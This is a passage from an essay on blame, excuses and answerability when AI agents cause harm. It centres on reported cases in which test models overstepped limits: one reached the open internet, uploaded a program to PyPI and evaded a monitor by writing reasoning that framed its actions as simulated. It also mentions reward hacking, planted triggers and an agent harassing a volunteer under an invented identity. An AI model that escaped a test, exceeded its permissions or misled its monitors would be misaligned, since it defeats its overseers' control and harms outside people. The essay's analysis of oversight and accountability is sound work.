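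A better way to identify the cause is to train the same saved copy of a model twice, once with the suspected tasks and once without them. Anthropic's experiment with the 80 tasks comes close to this, because the researchers also tested the model before the extra training and saw less misconduct. Its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31 and 33 per cent of runs in the simulated test, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. The company suspects that removing faulty tasks caused the drop, but the models differ in many other ways. The newer models also took these actions only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation.

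Even a perfect retraining experiment would not settle whether the model had an excuse, just as removing a tumour does not settle whether the patient had one. A developer could presumably train greed out of a model that had been fully able to resist it. The trustees need to know how the model responded to reasons before the retraining, so they should ask the developer to keep a copy of the old version.

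### Who answers for the harm

If the model has an excuse, or was never a candidate for blame, the victims will want to know who is responsible. Many philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", where nobody is responsible because the developers did not foresee what the model would do, the user could not control it, and the model is not a moral agent.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of "responsible": causing an outcome, having a duty that comes with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. On this account, an AI system can cause harm and have tasks. It cannot be legally liable, because no legal system treats it as a person, and it cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. In the PyPI case, Mythos 5 caused the harm, while Anthropic and its partner company, Irregular,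 had the duty to seal off the test. Even if no one were morally to blame, there could still be plenty of responsibility of the other kinds.

The philosopher Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that there is too much moral responsibility in such cases and not too little. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks that the parents may demand an answer from him, and that he owes them one, even if it is only that he took every care and is sorry. This is strict answerability, "strict" because it does not require fault. According to Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if both of these are true:

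1. She caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
2. She had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

His argument draws on John Gardner's idea that a reason remains after someone fails to do what it required. A father who could not take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver had a reason to protect pedestrians, and now that he has failed, he has a reason to do the next best thing, which includes giving the parents an answer.

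Many people who work on an AI system meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol's software makes a self-driving car speed up when fog seems to clear, and Dan has fitted tyres with less grip. Neither change alone would have caused the crash, and neither person was at fault, but both must answer for it. Each person's answerability does not shrink as more people become involved. The engineers, testers, regulators and executives may all be answerable for the whole crash, though some may have a stronger obligation to reply than others.

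This creates a new problem, because demanding an answer from everyone is impractical and picking out a few people would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone can solve it by volunteering, which gives others permission to hold her answerable without treating her unfairly. Anthropic did something like this in July when it said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although Irregular had built the tests.

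One could object that Kiener has changed the subject, since people who worry about a gap usually mean that nobody is to blame. He replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it is unclear why we would also need blame, though an inquiry may still find someone at fault. His reply seems right about an accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, but less convincing if the developer was careless. The victims would then want more than an explanation, and blame would express something true about how the developer treated them.

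In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) connect answerability with what someone could have done in advance. Nobody can approve every step of an agent that takes thousands, but whoever sets it to work can state beforehand what it may do and when it must stop and ask. That person is answerable because they had this opportunity. In Anthropic's four incidents, none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits.

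*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some arrangements leave nobody to hold to account. It describes an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw that publicly attacked a volunteer after he rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person operating it. The researchers checked the case for 20 conditions that they think make accountability unachievable, and found 17. This is a serious problem for the volunteer, but it doesn't refute Kiener, because whoever set up the agent still owed the volunteer an answer, even if he couldn't find out whom to ask. Even when many people are answerable, blame may not reach the right ones. Mock jurors who could not assign fault to an AI system often shifted some of it to the user or the victim.

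### Could the developer have foreseen it?

Developers may argue in their own defense that nobody could have predicted what training would produce. This excuse is sometimes valid. Betley and colleagues had not expected that training a model on insecure code would make it hostile in general conversation, and a company that trained a model this way in 2024 could hardly have foreseen the result. The excuse would be weaker for a company that did so in 2026, because it could have read their paper.

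As with John and the treadmill button, a developer can be at fault without having foreseen the exact harm. Anthropic could not have guessed that a model would look for a free email provider so that it could upload a program to PyPI. Blame depends on whether Anthropic had reason to expect that a model under test might act recklessly to complete its task.

The company had some warning. Its reports on earlier models had described milder examples of both biased reasoning and recklessness, and it had known about reward hacking for several model generations. It says that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. When it stopped to check them, it found problems in more than 10 per cent, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. These admissions weaken the excuse that it could not have foreseen the models' dispositions. But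 the company also stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to repair them, which someone indifferent to the danger would not have done, so it may have a partial excuse for the problems that remained.

The open internet connection is easier to judge. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it, but the company accepts that checking every connection beforehand or watching the tests live would have helped to reveal it. Both the mistake and these precautions were ordinary, so the novelty of AI does not excuse omitting the precautions.

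The excuse also gets weaker with time. After the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler told its clients that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". That counts against a company that leaves a test unsealed in August, but we should judge tests it ran in April, before either disclosure, by what the company knew then.

### Restriction and repair without blame

The trustees can take the account away from their system before anyone has decided whether it has an excuse, just as people who carry a dangerous infection may have to stay at home although they have done nothing wrong. The trustees need only have good evidence that the system is likely to do further harm and that the restriction will help. Because the restriction is meant to protect people, it should end when the danger does, however badly the system behaved.

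The measures Anthropic describes fit this pattern. It paused external security tests and its riskier training tasks, moved some tests to better-isolated machines, and built a monitor that blocks a model's escape attempts before they take effect. It also asked its partners to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the test ("You do not have internet access"). The model may act on a false claim or reason its way around it, but an instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open.

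The right repair depends on the cause. A model that acts on false information needs accurate information and a way to stop and ask. If the model has a planted trigger, the developer should search for the inputs that set it off and keep the model away from important work until they are found. If the model has a broad disposition to misbehave, the developer has to change the training and then test the model on tasks very different from the ones that taught it to misbehave.

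The model's own explanation should not determine whether these protections apply. When the company ran one of its existing monitors on the record of the PyPI attack, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when it was run without that reasoning.
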